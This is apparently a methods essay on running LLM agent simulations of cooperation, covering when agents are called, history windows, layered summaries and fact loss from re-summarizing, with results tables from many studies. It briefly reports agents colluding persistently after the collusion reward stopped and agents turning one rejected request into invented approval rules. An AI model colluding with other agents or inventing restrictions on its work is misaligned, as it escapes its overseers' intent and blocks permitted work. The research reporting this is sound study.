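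An agent that chooses to sleep for 50 rounds can't respond if the others stop contributing in the meantime. Experiments that let agents choose when to wake therefore also need a trigger that wakes an agent early when something happens to it.

### When agents answer too readily

All these designs save calls, and fewer calls can also make a simulation more realistic. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this against two archives of real email: 34,000 messages among 149 employees of the energy company Enron, and 165,000 among 1,104 participants in an internet standards body, the IETF. Each agent played one person. When active, it read its recent email and chose whether to reply, start a new conversation or do nothing.

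At first, Miao and colleagues called every agent every three hours. The network gradually fell silent because agents rarely started new conversations, and giving them longer histories and richer personal profiles did not solve the problem. Miao and colleagues then had 10% of the accounts send their real historical messages at the real times. This kept conversations going, but the other agents wrote too much. Miao and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them reluctant to leave a message unanswered. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in GATSim, where agents rarely turned down a proposal from family or friends, whatever their assigned personality.

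Miao and colleagues then compared four ways of deciding when an agent becomes active:

- **Fixed schedule:** every agent gets a call every three hours.
- **Self-chosen:** each agent says when it will next check its email.
- **Hour of day:** the software draws times from the hours at which the real person was usually active.
- **Hawkes process:** the software draws times from a statistical process in which each action temporarily makes another more likely.

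In a Hawkes process, the rate at which an agent becomes active at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ αβe^(−β(t − t_k)).

The first term, μ(t), is the agent's usual rate for that hour of the week. The sum runs over its past actions at times t_k. Each action raises the rate by αβ, and the increase then fades at speed β. One action directly leads to α others on average, so with α = 0.5 a spontaneous email starts a burst that averages two emails, including the first. Miao and colleagues fitted the process to each person's email from the 32 days before the simulation.

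The table gives the average results of four eight-day runs on the Enron data with GPT-4o mini. All values except those in the last three rows are errors compared with the real network, so lower is better.

| Measure | Fixed schedule | Self-chosen | Hour of day | Hawkes process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Weekend activity relative to weekdays | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
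| Patterns of two emails within 8 hours | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Patterns of three emails within 24 hours | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Number of contacts per person | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of contacts that go both ways | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Overlap in contacts from day to day | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Match with the ten best-connected people (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
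| Cost per run, Enron | $13 | $10 | $2.10 | $1.40 |
| Cost per run, IETF | $28 | $18 | $12 | $3.50 |

The fixed schedule cost the most and did worst on six of the eight accuracy measures. The Hawkes process cost the least and did best or tied for best on all eight. The hour-of-day scheme handled weekends poorly because it treats every day alike. The cheaper schemes saved money but little time, since all four took 33 to 40 minutes per Enron run.

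Much of the improvement came from the statistics rather than the language model. A Hawkes process with no language model had even lower errors for the daily rhythm (0.08), weekends (0.02) and two-way contacts (0.09). The language model helped mainly with patterns of three emails, where the Hawkes process alone had an error of 0.33. The method also needs a real record to fit, which an invented society doesn't have.

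The row most relevant to cooperation is the share of contacts that go both ways. A fixed schedule can make agents look more willing to return a favor than the people they represent, simply because the software keeps prompting them. This is an error in a simulation of people, but in a study of how AI agents treat each other, readiness to answer is part of their behavior, and a trigger fitted to human email would hide it.

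Another limitation of the fitted process is that Miao and colleagues let only an agent's own past actions raise its activity. This worked well enough for email, but in a cooperation experiment, an agent wouldn't become active any sooner after someone cheated it.

### Bursts of volunteering

People often act in bursts with long pauses between them, and cooperation in a crisis may depend on whether help arrives all at once. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how bursty volunteering was in 6.6 million records from Shenzhen from 2020 to 2023. It used the index B = (σ − m)/(σ + m), where m is the average gap between a person's activities and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 for a perfectly regular schedule, about 0 for random timing, and close to 1 for extreme bursts. Two thirds of active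 volunteers were bursty by a test that required B to be at least 0.3.

The next simulation ran 50 agents for 60 days with GPT-5 mini. One version called the model for every available agent every hour from 7:00 to 23:00. No agent was bursty, and the median burstiness (B) was −0.14. In two other versions, a Hawkes process determined when to call the model for an agent, and the model only chose a task or declined. The median B rose to 0.37, and calls fell from about 28,000 to between 700 and 900.

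We can learn little about the model from this result, because Zhang and colleagues built the bursts into the process. They set its parameters so that each spontaneous activity of a bursty agent would lead to a cluster of about 7 to 33 activities. When they removed the model and accepted every activity the process proposed, the median B barely changed, at 0.38 to 0.39, which confirmed that the timing came from the process. The evidence is also limited, since only 8 agents in one version and 15 in the other were active enough to be counted.

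The Hawkes process also had the side effect of making agents volunteer less, which matters more for cooperation experiments. The average fell by roughly three quarters, from 62 times with hourly calls to 13.5 or 16.8 with the Hawkes process, even though the new prompt encouraged agents to sign up and the original told them to decline if unsure. If the experiment had been about willingness to help, the choice of trigger would have determined much of the result.

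For each hour, Zhang and colleagues logged the probability of a call to the language model, whether one took place, and whether the model accepted the proposed activity, rejected it, or gave an unusable answer that the software replaced with a random task.

### When a default looks like loyalty

A default that repeats the last action can inflate a record of good behavior even more than a weekly plan does. An agent that contributes in round 1 and is not called again until round 200 appears to have cooperated 199 times in a row. In an extreme example, a GenWorld test used a rule to send agents home when an alarm sounded at 15:00. All 1,000 were at home at 15:00, 16:00 and 18:00, and emergency returns filled 37.5% of the day, exactly the nine hours from the alarm to midnight. The agents did not choose to comply, and Li and colleagues say the test does not predict how people would respond to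 a real alarm.

Defaults also prevent agents from changing their minds for no visible reason. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per round of defecting just to see what happens. The running example would contain about 100 such defections if the model made every decision, but only about five if the trigger called it for one decision in 20. The run with fewer calls would make cooperation look more stable than it is, and would rarely test how the group copes with a sudden defection.

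The simulation can miss forgiveness in the same way, because forgiveness may come after a quiet period, when a trigger based on change doesn't fire. Once contributions in the running example reach zero, nothing changes, so neither version of the trigger fires and no agent can restart cooperation. If the trigger fires mainly after offenses, the model also makes most of its decisions with a recent offense in the prompt, which could make the agents look more vindictive than they are.

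In a critical review of such simulations, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that calling the model less often may change how agents adapt and how much their behavior varies. A maximum interval between calls, such as 20 rounds, at least prevents a default from continuing indefinitely without a new call.

### Random audit calls

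An experimenter can estimate how many decisions a trigger misses by calling the model at randomly chosen steps where the trigger did not fire and recording what the agent would have done. To keep these calls from changing the run, the software must still play the default action and keep the model's answer out of the agent's memory.

Suppose the trigger fires for 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions in the running example, and the software audits 5% of the other 9,000. That takes 450 extra calls. If the model's choice differs from the default in 27 of them, or 6%, the trigger missed about 540 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 340 to 740. If the model's choice never differs, the trigger could still have missed up to about 60 decisions, which may be too many if a single defection can end cooperation.

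An audit would quickly expose the slow decline described above if the agents would have objected to it. The chance that a 5% audit samples none of the 100 decisions in the first ten rounds is 0.6%.

Some disagreement is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating some of the audit calls measures this noise. If two identical calls disagree 4% of the time, most of the 6% in the example may have nothing to do with the trigger. The audit prompt should be the same as for an ordinary call and allow the agent to carry on as before. Even then, the audit may overstate the number of missed decisions, since the email study suggests that agents tend to act simply because the software has prompted them.

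The audit measures disagreements only along the path the run took. If an agent would have defected in round 20 but the default cooperated instead, the audit can count one missed decision, but it can't measure how the other nine agents would have responded to the defection.

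## Shortening the history that agents read

In round 900 of the running example, an agent that reads the full record takes in about 450,000 tokens, even if the software has skipped some of its earlier calls. Experimenters can reduce that amount with a history window, a layered summary, each agent's own notes, or retrieval from a complete archive. These methods differ mainly in who decides what an agent remembers.

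A history window requires no judgment, because the software includes the latest rounds and drops the rest. The window can also be measured in encounters. An agent's last three encounters with a particular neighbor may go back three rounds or 300, so even a short window of this kind can keep an old defection in the agent's history. With a layered summary, a language model condenses whatever leaves the window, so it selects which events to keep.

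Agents that keep notes decide for themselves what to keep. In the original *Agentopia*, they read their recent weekly diaries and a scratchpad, a set of files they can edit. Luo explains that older diaries drop out of the prompt, so an agent has to copy the important parts into its scratchpad to keep them. An agent that writes down every unpaid debt will treat a debtor differently from one that writes down none, and an experimenter may well want to study that difference. But the agent has to recognize at the time that a small favor will matter 100 rounds later. Training may also influence what it writes down. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing effort to train agents to manage their own memory. A model that learned to remember what helps it finish tasks might leave out who helped whom.

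Retrieval keeps the whole record in storage and puts only selected entries into the prompt, as in Smallville. It works best when events differ, but most rounds of a public goods game look alike, and a program that ranks them by importance will tend to pick the ones with defections. If 20 of 1,000 rounds contain a defection and the program retrieves the ten it ranks highest, the agent may see only rounds with defections. Including exact totals in the prompt, such as how often each agent has contributed, would correct this impression and take up little space.

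### A token budget for the running example

Suppose each agent reads the last ten rounds in full, plus five summaries of 250 tokens and three milestones of 60 tokens. Each agent then reads 5,000 + 1,250 + 180 = 6,430 tokens per round, compared with 500,000 for the whole record at the end of the run. Over 1,000 rounds, the ten agents read about 64 million tokens instead of 2.5 billion. Writing the summaries adds little to this, because a single model that condenses each block of ten rounds for the whole group reads about half a million tokens during the run.

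If each summary covers ten rounds, the window and the summaries together go back 60 rounds. By the end of the run, the three milestones must cover the other 940, so each describes more than 300 rounds in about 45 words. Each time a summary is summarized again, new errors can also appear. If each milestone covers 50 rounds instead, the run ends with about 19 milestones and a prompt of roughly 7,400 tokens. That is still far shorter than the full record, so there is little reason to fix the number of milestones.

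As with a plain window, this method is much cheaper than caching the full record only if the ten agents share one stored copy of the prompt in each round. On Claude Fable 5.1, sharing reduces the cost from about $640 to about $95.

Dropping old rounds in blocks can save more money. The software can let the window grow from 10 to 19 rounds and then remove the oldest ten at once. The prompt then keeps the same opening for ten rounds, so caching also works from one round to the next. A plain window would cost about $30 this way, compared with $75 if it dropped one round at a time. But the agents would remember more at the end of each cycle than at the beginning. If contributions rise and fall every ten rounds, the changing window length may be the cause.

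### Three layers of memory in the Agentopia port

Luo's small port of Agentopia uses a layered summary in place of the scratchpads. Its planning and reflection prompts draw on three layers:

- complete event logs for the last five weeks
- a summary of about 200 words for each older week
- milestones of about 50 words, each distilled from a block of older summaries

The model that plays the environment writes the summaries, so the agents do not control what they contain. Over three runs with five agents each, it produced 695 summaries and 90 milestones. Every week that had left the five-week window had a summary. The summaries differed between runs. One agent's week 40 summary dealt with guilt about family in the first run, avoidance through writing in the second, and a promised visit in the third.

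This shows that the software can keep producing varied summaries for a simulated year, but not that the agents used them. A run without layered memory also completed all 52 weeks, and Luo did not compare how the agents behaved with and without this memory. One could do this by finding a promise that remains only in a milestone, continuing the simulation with and without that milestone, and checking whether the agent keeps the promise in each run.

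The layers also didn't keep every prompt within the context limit, so one of the three runs stopped in week 51. The length of five weeks of complete logs varies, since busy weeks produce more text. A window defined in weeks therefore also needs a token limit and a rule for what to shorten when the logs exceed it.

### Longer windows and less cooperation

Many models behave differently with ten rounds in view than with 80, so shortening the history can change an experiment's results. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four games, with windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. Two or three copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers stated a 99% chance of another round after each one and told the agents to maximize their long-run payoff. The agents had to reason in writing before they chose.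 The researchers ran each combination three times.

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In this version of the trust game, two players choose at the same time, and each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two players claims between 2 and 5 points. If the claims are equal, each player gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 subtracted for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

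The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3 | 93 | 99 | 58 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1 | 51 | 45 | 32 | 10 |
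| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15 | 38 | 40 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4 | 83 | 71 | 63 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 89 | 50 | 35 | 8 |

Most models rarely cooperated without any history, and cooperated most often with a window of one to five rounds. Longer windows lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% with a window of two rounds to 20.6% with 80.

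Liu and colleagues call a combination of model and game "immune" if cooperation stays at about 95% or more and "cursed" otherwise. Cooperation fell in all 18 cursed combinations when the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, but the drop ranged from 3 percentage points (Mistral 7B in the trust game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). The effect depends on the game as much as on the model, since GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every window of one round or more.

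Three runs per combination are also too few for precise averages, which makes the overall pattern more reliable than any single average. In the traveler's dilemma with a 40-round window, for example, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation with a standard deviation of 47 points, so some runs must have ended near full cooperation and others near none.

A calculation shows how a longer window could have this effect. Suppose each of the ten agents in the running example defects by accident in 1% of rounds. With a window of two rounds, an agent has a 17% chance of seeing at least one accidental defection by the other nine. The chance rises to 60% with ten rounds and 99.9% with 80. If agents retaliate against any defection they see, the length of the window largely determines how often they retaliate, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

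The agents' written reasoning only partly fits this account. When the history window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, words such as "risk" and "betray" stayed about as common, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. The models seem to have become less attentive to the benefits of cooperation rather than more fearful.

Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round window, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points in all four games. But 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate more.

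### Replacing the past with an invented one

A longer window contains more defections, but it also makes the prompt longer, which could itself impair a model's judgment. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the most recent rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table compares this with real histories of 80 rounds and two rounds.

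| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |

The prompts with invented records covered just as many rounds, so length alone can't explain the collapse. As the last column shows, all five models cooperated more with the invented records than with two real rounds alone, which suggests that the records did more than remove old offenses. A player who reads that its partner has cooperated 78 times has a good reason to cooperate. The effect weakened as the prompts included more real rounds, and with 40 of them, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation was back down to 12%.

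A second test, in the traveler's dilemma, used invented histories that mixed the lowest and highest claims. With only two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time, compared with 42% when the invented history was purely cooperative. Both Llama models cooperated 100% of the time, or just under, with either history.

Summaries can have similar effects because every summary edits the history. If a summarizer condenses 50 rounds into "the group mostly cooperated", it removes the few defections and can raise cooperation much as the invented records did. Keeping only the memorable quarrels can lower it. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the share of offenses in the summaries with their share in the full record.

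### Removing the written reasoning

Experimenters might also ask agents for only an action, without written reasoning, to save output tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this often reduced the collapse. With an 80-round window in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time this way and 7% with written reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning lets a model list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

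That example comes from a comparison that selects, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B's cooperation fell from 53% to zero. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% with two rounds to 25% with 80. Dropping the reasoning to save money may therefore raise or lower cooperation.

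### Memory in a moving crowd

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found an even steeper decline in a larger society. They placed 100 agents, all run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a two-dimensional plane for 500 steps. At each step, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, then played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby, with closer neighbors counting for more. Agents could therefore move away from a defector as well as retaliate. The software also reversed 3% of choices at random, so agents that chose to cooperate sometimes defected.

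The history window counted encounters with each neighbor separately. The results are averages over ten runs for agents with assigned personalities and three runs for agents without them.

| Encounters remembered per neighbor | Cooperation, with personalities | Average number of neighbors, with personalities | Cooperation, without personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 0.834 |
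| 2 | 0.139 | 2.7 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.5 | 0.509 |

When agents had no memory, cooperators gathered in large, stable clusters. When agents remembered one encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and nearly all defected.

In *The Memory Curse*, by contrast, agents without any history cooperated least. "No memory" means different things in the two studies, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Hishiki and colleagues always showed agents whether each neighbor was currently cooperating, which is close to a history window of one round.

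The last column also shows that the effect of memory depends on the rest of the prompt. Agents with assigned personalities almost stopped cooperating when they remembered three encounters, but agents without assigned personalities still cooperated about half the time. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that distrust starts with agents who have low agreeableness or high neuroticism, then spreads when agents have longer memories.

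They also used an automatic classifier to rate the tone of sentences about the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 without memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. Part of this decline could reflect how many neighbors were defecting. The decline also appeared in the first 30 steps, before the society had settled. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because half the agents began as defectors.

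### Evidence from newer models

*The Memory Curse* tested seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Hishiki and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is from the same period. They originally included a small Gemma model too, but withdrew those results pending further validation. Neither study shows whether the leading models of late 2026 respond to long histories in the same way.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested somewhat newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, they presented the same history as a table or as prose, with or without summary statistics. The presentation significantly changed cooperation only for GPT-5.2, by 6.2 points. This is weak evidence that the format of a record matters little, and ten rounds are too few to test a long window. In a separate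 simulation of social media, the length of the window significantly affected who interacted with whom for three of the four models.

Longer memory can also sustain joint behavior. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-6-Luna that could read their full history kept colluding in 72% of episodes after the reward for colluding stopped. With a window of five episodes, the rate was 24% over the first five episodes and zero over the next five. The test used only five starting histories, but it illustrates how a short window can make lasting collusion look temporary.

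*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many social episodes between the same two characters. It found that models acted less consistently when their memory contained every past interaction in full.

### Testing several windows

An experimenter who gave GPT-OSS-20B a history window of two rounds to save tokens would find that it cooperates reliably in the prisoner's dilemma. With a window of ten rounds, the length agents in the Energy Society had for their own actions, cooperation would collapse. Both results would be accurate for their setups, but neither would support a general claim about the model.

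Experimenters should therefore test several window lengths and report the outcome for each. In the running example, separate runs with windows of 2, 10 and 40 rounds need about 260 million input tokens in total, a tenth of what one run with the full record requires. The shorter lengths should be fairly close together, since cooperation by GPT-OSS-20B fell by more than half between windows of three and five rounds.

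Agents in the same society should normally have equal history windows, unless memory is the subject of the experiment. When Liu and colleagues paired two players running on the same model in the trust game, the one that saw two rounds of history cooperated 10 to 28 points more often than the one that saw 80. An experimenter who gives each model in a mixed society as much history as its context limit allows could easily mistake this effect for a difference in character.

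## Loss from summarizing summaries

In a layered summary, older events have usually been condensed more times. The summary of rounds 1 to 10 in the running example is written directly from the record, but the milestone that later replaces it is written from other summaries. Many agent systems instead keep a single rolling summary, which a model rewrites whenever new events arrive. The model can restore a detail that an earlier version left out if it writes from the record, but if it sees only the previous summary, that detail will be missing from every later version.

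*KVMem* (2026), a system for running agents with very long histories on one graphics card, explains that two different histories can have the same summary. Suppose Ana stops contributing and Ben retaliates in one history, while Ben stops first and Ana retaliates in another. A model could summarize both as "Ana and Ben fell out around round 40 and stopped contributing." No later reader, however capable, can work out from that sentence who stopped first.

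The general result is the data processing inequality from information theory: processing a text can't add information about the events behind it. Write X for what happened in an early round, H for the full record, S₁ for a summary of the record, and S₂ for a rewrite based on S₁ alone. The mutual information I(X; S) measures how much uncertainty about X, in bits, a reader of S loses on average. Then

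I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁) ≤ I(X; H).

*ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed notes for answering questions in several steps, extends the inequality to a chain of any length. This version assumes that later steps bring no new evidence about the early one. In a simulated society, they sometimes do. For instance, an agent may mention an old quarrel in a message, and that fact can then return to the summary. The inequality also doesn't determine how much each rewrite loses, which could be nothing if the model copied every word.

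### How quickly facts disappear

In a simple model, a fact survives each summarization pass by a language model with probability r, independent of earlier passes, so it survives k passes with probability r^k. With r = 0.9, a fact survives the two passes of a two-layer summary with probability 0.81, but survives 20 passes with probability 0.12. A rolling summary rewritten every ten rounds reaches 20 passes after 200 rounds.

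Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured retention rates close to 0.9. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, each of eight agents played one "life" in a world and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which played a different version of the same world. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% with GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, 10% and 6% of the original facts would remain after 20 notes.

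Liu's chains did better than that. Their notes leveled off at about half of the rules, because agents could rediscover a missing rule by playing. Each new note supplied a given missing rule 14% or 15% of the time. Combining the two rates predicts a plateau of about 55%, close to what Liu observed. Agents can't recover past events this way. Another round of a public goods game can teach an agent again how the pot works, but it won't reveal who defected in round 12.

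The model also treats all facts alike, which can make the loss look more even than it is. Suppose half the facts always survive and the other half survive each pass with probability 0.8. The average survival rate on the first pass is still 0.9, but after 20 passes 51% of the facts remain, instead of the 12% that would remain if every fact survived each pass with probability 0.9. Nearly all of the remaining facts are the kind the summarizer always keeps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's live database directly, which an agent receives only once and could lose by the third pass. In a cooperation experiment, an agent could just as easily lose the record of a single generous act in round 3.

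Summaries can also gain false content. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries by an agent that operates simulated phone and web apps. Up to 17.9% had no source in the apps' output or the previous summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers but 67.7% for open tasks, probably because the prompt asked for next steps as well as a record of events. Only a fifth of these unsupported tasks and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary added about as many again. They also affected what the agent did. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by carrying out a specific summary entry.

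An error can also bias later summaries. Once a summary describes Ben as unreliable, the model that updates it may record his next late payment as further proof and leave out his next favor. The retention model omits this effect because it assumes that each fact survives or disappears independently.

### Writing from the record or from the last summary

Liu's experiment separates the loss caused by summarizing once from the loss caused by summarizing repeatedly. In a second kind of chain, the next agent still received only 300 characters, but the model that wrote the summary could read the full record of all earlier lives. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's results in the ten worlds where it lost most.

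| What the agent knew about earlier lives | Average score in lives 5 to 8, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own history, having played every life itself | 4.24 |

Repeated condensing accounts for 1.82 points (70%) of the 2.59-point gap between the first and last rows. The share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each in its own ten worst worlds. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was much smaller, at 0.64 points, and notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of those points.

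GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it solved within two lives, but about a point in worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. The loss was greatest for rules that took several lives to discover, because no single writer had enough evidence to state them. The equivalent in a cooperation experiment would be a free rider who contributes nothing every 15th round. A model that summarizes ten rounds at a time sees at most one lapse per block, and may treat each one as an accident and leave it out.

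The survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) includes a smaller test. Colaco and Lahjouji describe memory compression as a rate-distortion problem, a trade-off between the space a memory takes up and the errors it causes. An agent running on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, read a long document in chunks that contained 12 facts. It either repeatedly overwrote its memory with a new summary or kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one when asked. Recall stayed near 0.95 with the archive but was between 0.33 and 0.56 with overwritten summaries.

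This gap is large, but it doesn't establish Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries. Recall was lowest when the agent summarized most often, but the agent lost close to half the facts even when it summarized least often. In the simple retention model, the share of facts lost, 1 − r^k, grows more slowly with each pass because fewer facts remain to lose, which is the opposite of their prediction. Faster growth would require each rewrite to do more damage than the last, which could happen if errors in one summary affect later ones. A model this small also summarizes poorly, so the exact recall figures are weak evidence about current agents.

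### Weaker reactions and repeated actions

A summary can change an agent's behavior even when the lost information is easy to look up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this in the same simulated apps, which the agent could query again at any time. They stopped the agent at many decision points, gave it different versions of its history, and sampled 24 next actions for each version. They then scored how much each mix of actions differed from the mix under the full history, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

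| Version of the history | Divergence from the full history |
|---|---|
| Old summary plus the newest events word for word | 0.149 |
| New summary that includes the newest events | 0.233 |
| Old summary without the newest events | 0.289 |

Leaving out the newest events raised the divergence by 0.140, and including them in the summary reversed only 0.056 (40%) of that increase. Recent events therefore lost more than half of their measurable influence when a model summarized them. If this carries over to cooperation, agents may react less to a defection they read about in a summary than to the same defection in the record, which would look like forgiveness.

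Agents also repeat themselves more when they work from summaries. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent made the same tool call twice and got the same result. With Qwen3-8B on a set of programming-style tasks, this happened in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. In a separate test, the agent immediately repeated its last call 3.3% of the time when the record of that call was present and 48.8% when the record was missing.

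In a society, the same weakness could lead an agent to apologize twice, ask again for a loan it has already received, or punish one offense several times. Repeated punishment would look vindictive in the data, although the agent might just have lost track of the first one.

### Ten agents, ten versions of a quarrel

The evidence so far comes from agents that work alone or in sequence. In a society, members can also remember the same events differently. Suppose each of the ten agents in the running example keeps its own two-layer summary, with r = 0.9 and independent losses. The chance that all ten still know who defected first in an old quarrel is 0.81^10, or 12%. On average, about two of them have lost the fact.

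Details lost in repeated summarizing can prolong a feud between agents that are not especially vindictive. Suppose Ana and Ben each retaliate once against an unprovoked defection and accept retaliation for their own. Ana defects, Ben retaliates, and the feud should end there. But if Ana's summary has dropped her own defection, Ben's response looks unprovoked, so she retaliates. Ben, whose summary is accurate, now sees a second unprovoked defection. A shared summary would prevent this disagreement, but any mistake in it would mislead all ten agents.

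A summary can also turn a single lapse into a character trait. A model that has to be brief may write "Ben is unreliable" instead of "Ben gave nothing in round 40, after losing his harvest". Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found a similar overgeneralization in office and coding tasks. In one case, the software rejected an agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the agent's summary turned this into a general need for approval. Two AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of summaries from one small open model and 2.4% from another. At those rates, a run with 100 summaries would contain one or two such summaries.

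It is less clear how much such sentences matter. Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agents from the same point. The agents asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 with the original summaries, but the difference was not significant. *The Memory Trap* (2026) also reports that agents overgeneralize from harmless interactions when they write or use memories, but neither study involves a society.

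The closest evidence from a multi-agent game is in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026). Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which a "good" team tries to complete missions and a hidden "evil" team tries to sabotage them. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote observations about each other, which they could read in later games. Some descriptions recurred, such as "subtle", which the agents used 38 times for one player, Charlie. In games 21 to 50, the two players with the most favorable descriptions up to game 20 joined 46% more mission teams than the two with the fewest.

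The game assigned roles at random each time, so a good reputation was no evidence that a player was currently on the good team. This looks like the trait problem, although the agents also took roles into account. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, and some warned each other against relying on past games. The comparison covers only four players in one series, and they may have differed in skill or speaking style. Ellawela also didn't test agents that could read the full logs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of having any memory.

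Agents can distort their accounts further when they pass them on. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a cooperation experiment, one agent witnesses an action and the others learn of it only from the witness's public message, which mixes a description of the action with the witness's judgment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment in which agents pass a message down a chain. The message changed significantly faster when the agents were not told to be accurate. These agents distorted it about as much as agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, with no statistically significant difference.

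Agents may not correct such errors by talking to each other either. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were prone to shared false memories of facts they could have checked. None of these multi-agent studies runs the same cooperation game once with repeatedly rewritten summaries and once with the full record, so the size of the effect on cooperation is still unknown.

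### Remedies and what they cost

The improvement that takes the least compute is to store the full record outside the prompt and write each milestone from the rounds it covers rather than from their summaries. In the running example, a model reads the record once more, which adds 500,000 tokens, and each fact is summarized once instead of twice.

A model writing a summary has to read the whole record so far to catch patterns that span many rounds. If one model does this every ten rounds and writes a summary for the group, it reads about 25 million tokens over the run, a hundredth of what the agents read in a full run. If each agent writes its own summary this way, the total is about 250 million. Rereading the record before every decision would cancel the savings. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives this as the reason agents that store their full history still act on a condensed version.

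Agents could also search the archive themselves. This worked well for Colaco and Lahjouji, but their questions specified which fact the retrieval program had to find. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it. Ana, for example, has no reason to search for a defection she no longer knows about. Prompting agents to search before every act of retaliation would help, but the prompt might also make them more cautious.

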